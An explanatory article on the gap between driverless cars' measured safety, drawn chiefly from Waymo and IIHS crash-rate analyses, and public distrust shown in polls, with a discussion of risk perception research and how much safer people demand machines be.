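# Why people distrust autonomous systems that do not communicate, even when their measured risk is lower

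## The gap between safety records and public trust

An autonomous system is a machine that controls a vehicle or a process for long stretches without a person directing each action. Examples include driverless taxis, airliner autopilots and metro trains with nobody in the cab. Some of these machines have a lower measured risk than people who do the same job, but the public often trusts the machines less. Measured risk is the harm counted per unit of use, such as injury crashes per million miles.

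Driverless cars show this gap. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars' rate of injury crashes is 82% lower than that of comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,112 American adults which is currently safer to ride in, a driverless car or one driven by an average person. 7% chose the driverless car and 65% chose the car driven by an average person (*Driverless Cars*, 2026).

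Waymo's figure covers only its own cars in the places where it operates, while YouGov's respondents may have had any driverless car in mind, including makes with a worse safety record or none. The two numbers therefore don't measure quite the same thing, but the mismatch is large and appears in nearly every poll on the subject.

### What people said in the polls

Most American adults say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a similar result from a national survey of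 8,567 adults in February and March, in which 24.7% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 23% for Pew's two comfortable groups combined.

Americans have become less confident in the safety of driverless cars since 2018, even as more of them expect the cars to be common soon. In a poll conducted in October 2025 and published in April 2026, Gallup asked people which mix of cars would make US roads safest. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 13% chose all driverless cars, down from 18% in 2018, and another 6% chose mostly driverless cars. The share choosing all or mostly human-operated cars rose from 47% to 58%. Over the same seven years, the share expecting driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

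Outside the United States, attitudes vary considerably. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries whether they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car, and 36% said safe and 36% unsafe. In Asia Pacific 45% would feel safe, as would 41% in Latin America, while 53% in North America and 49% in Europe would not. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy. The other countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In* (2026), a repost of a motoring magazine's story. Singapore stood out in the survey, with 43% taking a positive view.

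Living near driverless cars does not seem to be enough to make people trust them. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo carries paying passengers. Most were sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used such a service.

### Where the polls disagree

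Ipsos found an even split, but a larger study found that most people were uncomfortable. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the question "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" On a scale from 0 to 10, 57% answered between 0 and 3, which the study counted as uncomfortable. The difference is probably due in part to which countries took part, since most of the 29 are European. Timing may also contribute, because the fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026 and some of the answers date from before most people had seen a robotaxi. Nationality explains less than the regional averages suggest, since differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes across the study's questions. The rest is variation between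 people within the same country.

Polls differ even on a factual question such as how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found 10% in October 2025, Pew 5% the following February, Batur and Pendyala 7% at about the same time, and YouGov 4% in May. The share of people who have ever done something should not fall by half in a few months, so the spread must come from sampling, wording and what respondents take "driverless" to mean. A gap of three or four points between polls is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

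Whether public trust is rising or falling is also in dispute. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year, which asked how much drivers would trust each of the industry's numbered levels of automation to make a crash less likely. Trust in Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays in charge, rose over the period. Trust fell in Level 4, where the car drives itself under some conditions without anyone needing to pay attention, and in Level 5, where it would do so anywhere.

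YouGov's American polls show some warming toward driverless cars. The share very or somewhat enthusiastic about their development was 26% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) from March, 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) from September, and 32% in May 2026. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the seven-point rise is probably, but not certainly, real. It may not conflict with the AAA Foundation and Gallup results, because the AAA Foundation's series ends in the summer of 2025 and Gallup's fieldwork in October 2025, whereas YouGov's rise happened after September 2025. However, enthusiasm is not a judgement about safety, and one poll is weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

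### Riding, safety and permission

Pollsters ask at least three different questions about driverless cars, and news reports often treat the answers as interchangeable. For example, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that 73% of Britons would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, while the repost on AutoSpies gives the same figure for discomfort about allowing such cars on the roads.

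"Would you ride?" is about what a person intends to do, and the answer can depend on price, curiosity or whether they like driving. The answer to "Is it safe?" is a belief that a crash record can contradict. "Should it be allowed?" calls for a political judgement, which involves other road users, jobs and who pays after a crash. In May 2026, YouGov asked the same Americans versions of all three questions.

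| What YouGov asked in May 2026 | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you want to ride in a driverless car? | 36% (4% already had) | 55% | 10% |
| How safe would you feel as a passenger in one? | 29% | 61% | 11% |
| Which is safer to ride in now, a driverless car or one with an average driver? | 7% | 65% | 27% |
| Would widespread use cut deaths and injuries in traffic? | 21% | 34% | 45% |
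| Should driverless taxis operate in your city or town? | 31% | 51% | 18% |

Only 7% of Americans rated the driverless car safer than an average driver, but 36% would ride in one or already had. At least 29% were therefore open to riding without believing the car was safer, so willingness to ride is a poor measure of how safe people think driverless cars are.

In two British polls, the share of people who supported driverless cars was close to the share willing to ride in them. YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults in Great Britain on 29 January whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads, and 20% said yes while 62% said no. When the same sample was asked next about travelling in one if the law allowed it, 23% were willing and 68% were unwilling. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a June survey of 1,053 London residents for the city's government, found that 29% supported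 robotaxis, 42% opposed them, and 29% were likely to use them.

People who support self-driving vehicles in principle may also want tighter rules. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of these vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. In YouGov's May survey, 71% of the Americans polled wanted more regulation.

Some of the opposition has nothing to do with safety. Asked to tick every disadvantage of a driverless taxi, 59% of those Americans ticked job losses for human drivers, the same share as ticked technical malfunctions. Jervis reports that job losses are what Britons fear most. In the London survey, however, only 25% named jobs, well behind the vehicle's response to unexpected situations (48%), the risk of collisions (41%) and system failure (39%). The format probably explains some of this difference, because Londoners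 could pick only three concerns and Americans could pick as many as they liked. Job losses seem to worry many people, but fewer put them first. A better crash record gives people who object on behalf of taxi drivers no reason to change their minds.

### Trains and metros

People accept driverless trains more readily than driverless cars. The AAA Foundation asked American drivers how comfortable they would be with Level 5 automation in several kinds of transport. Drivers were most comfortable with subways and trains, and that comfort rose over the years of the survey. Comfort fell for every kind of road vehicle the survey asked about, whether a personal car, a rental, a robotaxi or a bus.

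London shows the same split. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found in November 2026 that most residents would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, though they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

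The surveys do not show why, but one reason may be that trains run on fixed tracks, where little unexpected happens. Londoners have also had decades to get used to the Docklands Light Railway, whose trains have an attendant on board but no driver in a cab. Whatever the reason, the public does not object to automation as such.

### Trust, reliance and transparency

In everyday speech, "trust" means several things that need to be kept apart to understand the evidence. Here it means a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects them to go well. For example, a passenger trusts a driverless taxi when she gets into the back and starts reading, expecting to arrive unhurt.

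Reliance means using a system or leaving it in control, whether or not one trusts it. A pilot may distrust the autopilot but leave it engaged because the airline's procedures require it. Someone may take a robotaxi at two in the morning because no other car is available. Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported in October 2026 that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined while their consideration of using it had increased. Rising ridership is therefore weak evidence of rising trust. In a YouGov poll of 1,002 Americans, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were not factors.

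Calibrated trust matches what a system can do. A driver with calibrated trust lets a Level 2 car steer on a clear motorway and takes over before roadworks that the system handles badly. Falling asleep at the wheel of the same car is overtrust, which is trust that exceeds the system's abilities. Calibrated trust is a better goal than greater trust, because a campaign that persuaded people to trust a dangerous car would count as a success if trust were the only measure.

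Transparency has two forms. Operating transparency means showing people, during use, what the system detects, what it plans to do and where it is uncertain. A driverless taxi's screen might mark the pedestrian the car is waiting for, or a cockpit display might show that the autopilot has stopped holding altitude and begun a descent. Testing transparency means showing people how a system was tested, by whom, under what conditions and with what failures. A carmaker can provide this by publishing its crashes along with the miles driven, the roads and the weather, and an aircraft maker can do so by letting outside pilots see failed test flights as well as successful ones. A company can provide either form without the other. For example, a car with a fully published test record may still brake hard without showing its passengers why.

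### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that people misjudge the risk, and polls offer some support for it. More Americans expect the spread of driverless cars to raise the number of deaths and injuries than to lower it, and 72% think a car is safer with themselves driving than with no driver. If driverless cars are as safe as Waymo's figures indicate, not all of that 72% can be right. If misjudgement explains most of the distrust, good information about the safety record, or a few uneventful rides, should close most of the gap.

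The safety figures may also leave out something that matters. Londoners most often named how the car would respond to unexpected situations as their concern, and 53% of Americans in YouGov's May survey chose a similar one. A crash rate averaged over millions of mostly ordinary miles is a poor guide to what a car will do at a fire scene or a police cordon. It also doesn't establish who is liable afterwards, which 40% counted as a disadvantage. People may know the crash rate and still withhold trust for these reasons.

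The remaining explanation is that people distrust a system that does not report what it is doing, why, or how close it is to its limits. A taxi driver who brakes sharply can say that a cyclist pulled out. When a silent car brakes sharply, the passenger cannot tell a good decision from a fault. Even if the car's average record is excellent, a well-informed passenger has some reason to withhold trust, because the record does not show whether this particular ride is going wrong. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and that people who have ridden in autonomous cars want this as much as people who have not. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since people could just as well want control because they doubt the car's skill.

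All three can be true at once, of different people or of the same person. Driverless metros complicate the argument that silence causes distrust, because they give passengers no more insight into their decisions than driverless cars do, yet people accept them more readily. If silence matters, it presumably matters most when the machine makes many decisions and passengers can see how any of them might go wrong.

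## How the risk of an automated system is measured

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes compares the number of crashes per mile for its own cars with the number for people driving in the same places. The company's own rate is easy to work out, but the human rate takes more judgement and is more open to dispute.

### Building a crash rate

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in about 182 crashes that injured somebody, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77 per million miles, which would mean about 1,023 such crashes over the same distance. The Waymo cars therefore had 82% fewer. The counts include crashes regardless of who caused them and whether the injured person was in the car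 or outside it.

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and the miles people drove in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too few miles for a comparison.

The human rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate measures how often one of its cars is in a crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower number would make a robotaxi look over 70% worse, relative to people, than it is.

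Crashes are more frequent in dense districts than in quiet ones, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It cannot do the same for time of day because the records of human mileage are annual averages.

Reporting also differs, because a robotaxi company must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while many human drivers report theirs to nobody. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and Waymo raises the human count to make up for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, and its cars had 82% fewer of those than human drivers.

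### Who did the counting

Waymo's own researchers produced most of the published comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023) covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles and reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars were not significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types. Both papers passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

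Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving only the newest cars, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so the modern brakes and sensors on ordinary cars explain little of the difference.

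A company that evaluates its own safety invites suspicion. Asked about this in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy Lee, a journalist who follows the industry, could think of nothing obvious that Waymo was withholding. He agreed that outsiders should do some of the analysis, for which the data were already available.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, examined the reports that robotaxi companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded about a quarter of those, for instance because a person had been driving or the car had only run over debris. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and judged whether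 a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. This is a reduction of 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The injury figure excludes seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity, but if all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%.

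Waymo raised the count of human drivers' crashes to allow for unreported ones, whereas Teoh and colleagues limited the count of automated vehicles' crashes to those that people would report. These very different methods gave results of 81% and 82%, which is good evidence that neither result is an artifact of its method.

The Waymo and IIHS estimates agree much less well in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers, while the IIHS figures show 76% fewer injury crashes and only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The disagreement is mostly about the human crash rate. Waymo puts the rate of injury crashes for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS estimate, by Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS rate to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's. The same allowance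 brings the two rates almost exactly into line in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Geography probably accounts for most of the difference between the IIHS and Waymo figures. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts its cars serve. Waymo's choice is defensible because its cars drive there, but it greatly affects the result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 crashes expected of human drivers. If the human rate in San Francisco were 1.9, the overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%. The lower figure probably understates Waymo's reduction, but it is still large.

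IIHS also had to use the mileage that Waymo publishes, because federal rules do not require companies to report miles and no other operator provides enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This method does not need mileage data, but it cannot show how often crashes happen.

### Why the record is weaker on deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that hundreds of millions of miles of driving produce only a few. The simplest case is a system that has had none. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn is ln 20, or about 3. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

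Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on US roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman uses the same rule to calculate that about 300 million miles without a death would show an average of at least 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

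Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the RAND figure, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, one person died when several vehicles collided in San Francisco, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. According to a Waymo spokesperson cited in Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that September while the car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. The spokesperson said another vehicle struck the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off.

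A third death came in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The 271.3 million miles do not cover this death because they stop in June and exclude Dallas. *has waymo caused a fatal crash*, a page by the law firm Reyes Law, lists only these three deaths through August and adds that the records do not establish that a Waymo caused any of them.

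Comparing those deaths with the human record requires the right unit. A two-car crash that kills three people can be counted as three deaths, one fatal crash, or two vehicles involved in a fatal crash. The national death rate counts deaths. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an opinion article that puts American road deaths at more than 39,000 in a year. Over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. It would be unfair to hold Waymo to this rate, because the national figure divides each death by everybody's miles, while a death in a collision between a Waymo and another car is divided by Waymo's miles alone.

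Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark. On non-freeway roads in the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million miles, about a third of the human rate.

Two fatal crashes are too few to give a precise rate, though. The Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare independent events, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.22 for the expected number of crashes. Over Waymo's mileage, that is 0.09 to 2.66 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 2.2. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would be expected to have had about six fatal crashes by now, and would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance.

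| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Death | 2 | 6 | 67% fewer | 96% fewer to 21% more |

These intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they account for chance but not for uncertainty in the benchmark, such as that in San Francisco. The evidence is still strong for injuries, including serious ones, but suggestive at best for deaths. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

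Neither death looks like the Waymo's fault, but the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles also includes crashes in which somebody else hit a careful driver, so leaving out both deaths would make the comparison unequal. With a count of zero, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate, but that bound would need to be compared with a rate for fatal crashes that the human driver caused. Fault is a legal finding and is hard to extract from crash records. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes, but they did not sort the 900,000 human crash involvements in the same way.

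Waymo may fairly soon have driven enough miles to show whether its fatal crash rate is below the human rate. With three fatal crashes in 400 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be just below the human rate. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months, so it could pass 400 million in early 2027. Measuring the rate precisely would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that rate could be estimated to within 20%.

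Risk can also be estimated by simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and because they reconstruct crashes that people had, they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

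### What the average leaves out

The 271.3 million miles combine every version of the software and hardware that has driven without a human driver. Waymo pools them because a single version would have too few miles to analyse. Newer versions do not seem to be worse, at least on injuries. Waymo's figures to December 2025 also showed 82% fewer injury crashes, and the reduction stayed the same while the mileage grew by 59%. But an update installed last week has driven almost no miles, so the average would barely change even if it were dangerous.

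A flaw in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars at once, whereas a driver's bad habit endangers those nearby. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said it had finished installing a correction on 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents came after the installation date (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the illegal passes it covered added nothing to the injury rate, even though they could have injured a child stepping out from behind a bus.

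Shared faults also make the statistics less reliable, because the Poisson intervals assume that crashes are independent. If one flaw can cause many crashes in the same week, a long record with few crashes is weaker evidence of safety than its mileage suggests, and the true intervals are wider. The advantage of shared software is that one good correction fixes every car, whereas human drivers cannot all be corrected at once.

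A safety record is also weak evidence about conditions that the cars have rarely met. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities without much snow, and the company ran into trouble on freeways in 2026. Several of its cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, but paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Later that month the motoring site Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one still without a fix.

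All of this is consistent with the 82% figure, because a car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still handle a freeway closure badly, and crash rates don't count incidents without a collision. But it gives some support to the Londoners and Americans who told pollsters they worried about unexpected situations.

### Aviation's much stricter target

Aircraft regulators assess risk before crashes accumulate. For airliners, American and European rules require designers to show that any failure with catastrophic results, usually the loss of the aircraft, will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A car averaging 25 miles an hour would be in a fatal crash about once in 1.8 million hours at the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. The aviation target is several hundred times stricter, though the two numbers measure different things because the target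 applies to each kind of equipment failure separately and leaves out pilots' mistakes.

Flying cannot practically confirm that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft in continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate of the whole system from the failure rates of its parts. If a system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the failures are independent, and two computers running the same faulty program can fail at the same moment.

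Waymo makes a comparable argument before it releases new software. Its "safety case" lists the hazards, the criteria for each and the evidence that the cars meet them. The overall goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is a judgement, so outsiders cannot check it against a number as they can with the aviation target.

### Drunk drivers and the cost of waiting

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An automated car that beats this average may therefore be no safer than a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues accept this, but add that comparing the cars with the way people actually drive is also legitimate. That comparison is probably the right one for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, because its roads do have drunk drivers on them. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home has more reason to compare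 it with careful drivers.

Nobody has a good crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody knows how many miles careless drivers drive. As a rough calculation, suppose careless drivers accounted for half of all human crashes and none of the miles. The rate of injury crashes for everyone else would fall from 3.77 to about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. On the same assumption, the human rate for fatal crashes would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.74 would then mean two fatal crashes where careful drivers would have had three, a difference far too small to show which is safer.

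If the cars are already safer, waiting for better evidence also leads to avoidable injuries. In the opinion article that Schneier quotes, a neurosurgeon compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. The comparison is imperfect because a trial assigns patients to the treatment at random and keeps the drug the same throughout, whereas Waymo chooses where its cars drive and keeps changing the software.

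Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, used a model in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) to compare introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, because people would go on dying in ordinary crashes during the wait. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

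Their result depends on the cars being safer. That now looks well established for injuries on city streets. It is likely but unproven for deaths, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to judge safety there. A company that deploys early and has a notorious crash may also delay the benefits it hoped to bring forward. Teoh and colleagues note that two such crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

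## Why people ask more of machines than of people

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, but the death that drew the most attention was that of a pedestrian killed by Uber's self-driving test car in Arizona. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) draw this contrast in *How safe is safe enough?* and argue that many people will refuse driverless cars unless the cars meet a standard that may be unrealistically high. People demand this standard partly because of how they judge risks of any kind.

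### Chosen risks, imposed risks and dread

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) tried to estimate how much risk society accepts by examining the risks it already tolerated. He used national accident records to calculate deaths per hour of exposure for several activities, and compared them with a rough dollar value for each activity's benefits. People seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they chose, such as hunting, than from those imposed on them, such as the supply of electricity.

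People still quote the figure of 1,000, but it rests on very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's numbers in *Revealed Preferences* and found that the curve for imposed risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. The curves they fitted to the rest of the data crossed, so there is no fixed ratio between chosen and imposed risks. The benefits were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and personal control matter, but thought any number put on their effect was speculative.

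Starr counted motor vehicles as an imposed risk, though many drivers would call driving a choice. A driverless car is a chosen risk for its passenger and an imposed one for the cyclist in the next lane. If people mind imposed risks more than chosen ones, they should be more willing to ride in driverless cars than to allow them on their streets. YouGov's polls show this difference, but it is only three points in Britain and five in the United States.

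Starr's method relied on what people did, so it could not show how they saw the risks. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the American psychologist Paul Slovic, describes surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was, how much control people had over it and whether it could kill many at once. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Slovic called one "dread", which combined a lack of control, a feeling of dread and the potential for catastrophe. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe or poorly understood.

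People thought hazards that scored higher on dread were riskier, and wanted governments to regulate them more strictly. Experts' rankings followed expected deaths more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first.

Driverless cars were not yet on sale when Slovic wrote, but they would probably score high on unfamiliarity and lack of control and fairly low on catastrophe, since a car crash rarely kills many people. Slovic also argued that people treat an accident in an unfamiliar system as a warning of worse to come. A train crash may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families because people think they understand trains, whereas a minor accident at a nuclear plant suggests that nobody has the technology under control.

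This may be why the Uber death increased fear of autonomous cars so much. The share of Americans who said they were too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after the crash, according to American Automobile Association polls that Shariff and colleagues cite.

A strong reaction to an early death is partly justified by statistics. A new fleet that had fatal crashes at the human rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles would have only about a 6% chance of one in its first 3 million miles. A death that early is therefore a reason to doubt the fleet, while one more death among human drivers adds no new information about their risk. The same reasoning does not justify distrusting another company's cars that have already driven hundreds of millions of miles.

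Gallup found that people became more uneasy about self-driving cars between 2018 and 2025, even as the cars became more common. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not a good explanation of recent opinion, though few of the people Gallup polled had ever ridden in one.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

Shariff and colleagues measured the standard directly in three studies with 4,566 participants. In the first, YouGov asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. About half answered for a self-driving car from Uber or Lyft, and the rest for a human driver whose safety the company had calculated from driving data. Participants answered on a slider from 0%, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100%, meaning no accidents.

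Only 11% of people would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, but even fewer would ride with a human driver at that level. The 11% figure is therefore weaker evidence of prejudice against machines than it looks. Shariff and colleagues suggest that a few enthusiasts would ride in a self-driving car no matter how poor its safety record. At higher levels of safety, more people accepted the human than the car, and the difference was statistically clear at 75% and 90%.

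In the second study, 896 people stated how safe a self-driving car or a human driver had to be before they would ride. They answered with a percentile, so 75 meant safer than 75% of American drivers. At every level except the lowest, people were less willing to ride in the car than with an equally safe human. At the lowest level, 19 people would accept a self-driving car that ranked among the least safe 1% of drivers, but only one would accept such a human. The question described safety as a reduction in the risk of dying and then asked for a percentile, so some participants may have confused the two.

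On average, people in the third study required a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. This 11-point difference is the clearest measure of how much more people ask of machines. Nobody knows the crash rate of a driver at the 79th percentile, so Waymo's cars can't be compared with the higher standard.

### How people rate their own driving

Most people believe they are more skilled than the average person, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon cites a 1975 survey in which 94% of professors at the University of Nebraska rated their teaching as above average.

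In their first study, Shariff and colleagues also asked what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the participant. The median answer was 66%. A driver who gave this answer would expect to have 3.4 accidents over a distance in which the average driver has 10.

| Driver | Accidents over the same distance |
|---|---|
| Average driver | 10 |
| Driverless car, 10% safer than average | 9 |
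| Driverless car, 50% safer | 5 |
| The participant, by her own estimate | 3.4 |
| Driverless car, 68% safer (the IIHS estimate of Waymo's reduction in police-reportable crashes) | 3.2 |
| Driverless car, 82% safer (Waymo's estimate of its reduction in injury crashes) | 1.8 |

To a driver who believes she is 66% safer than average, a car that is 10% safer than average seems more than two and a half times as dangerous as driving herself. She would also turn down a car that is 50% safer than average. If she is really an average driver, she would then have 10 accidents instead of five. Because of her belief, she requires a car to be 66% safer than the average driver, when otherwise she would accept any improvement on the average.

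The table also shows that this belief cannot explain all the distrust of today's best cars. If she accepted the IIHS or Waymo estimate, she would have a reason to prefer the Waymo even to her own driving. She could refuse it on safety grounds only if she doubted the estimates, thought they didn't apply to her roads, or rated her own driving even higher.

An answer of 66% could be correct, because a minority of bad drivers can cause a large share of accidents. If careless drivers caused half of all accidents while driving hardly any of the miles, everyone else could truthfully answer 50%. The slider also did not let participants say they were worse than average. The percentile question in the second study avoids both problems, since only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median participant in that study claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. According to Bonnefon,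 5% gave themselves 100 out of 100, the score for the best driver in the country.

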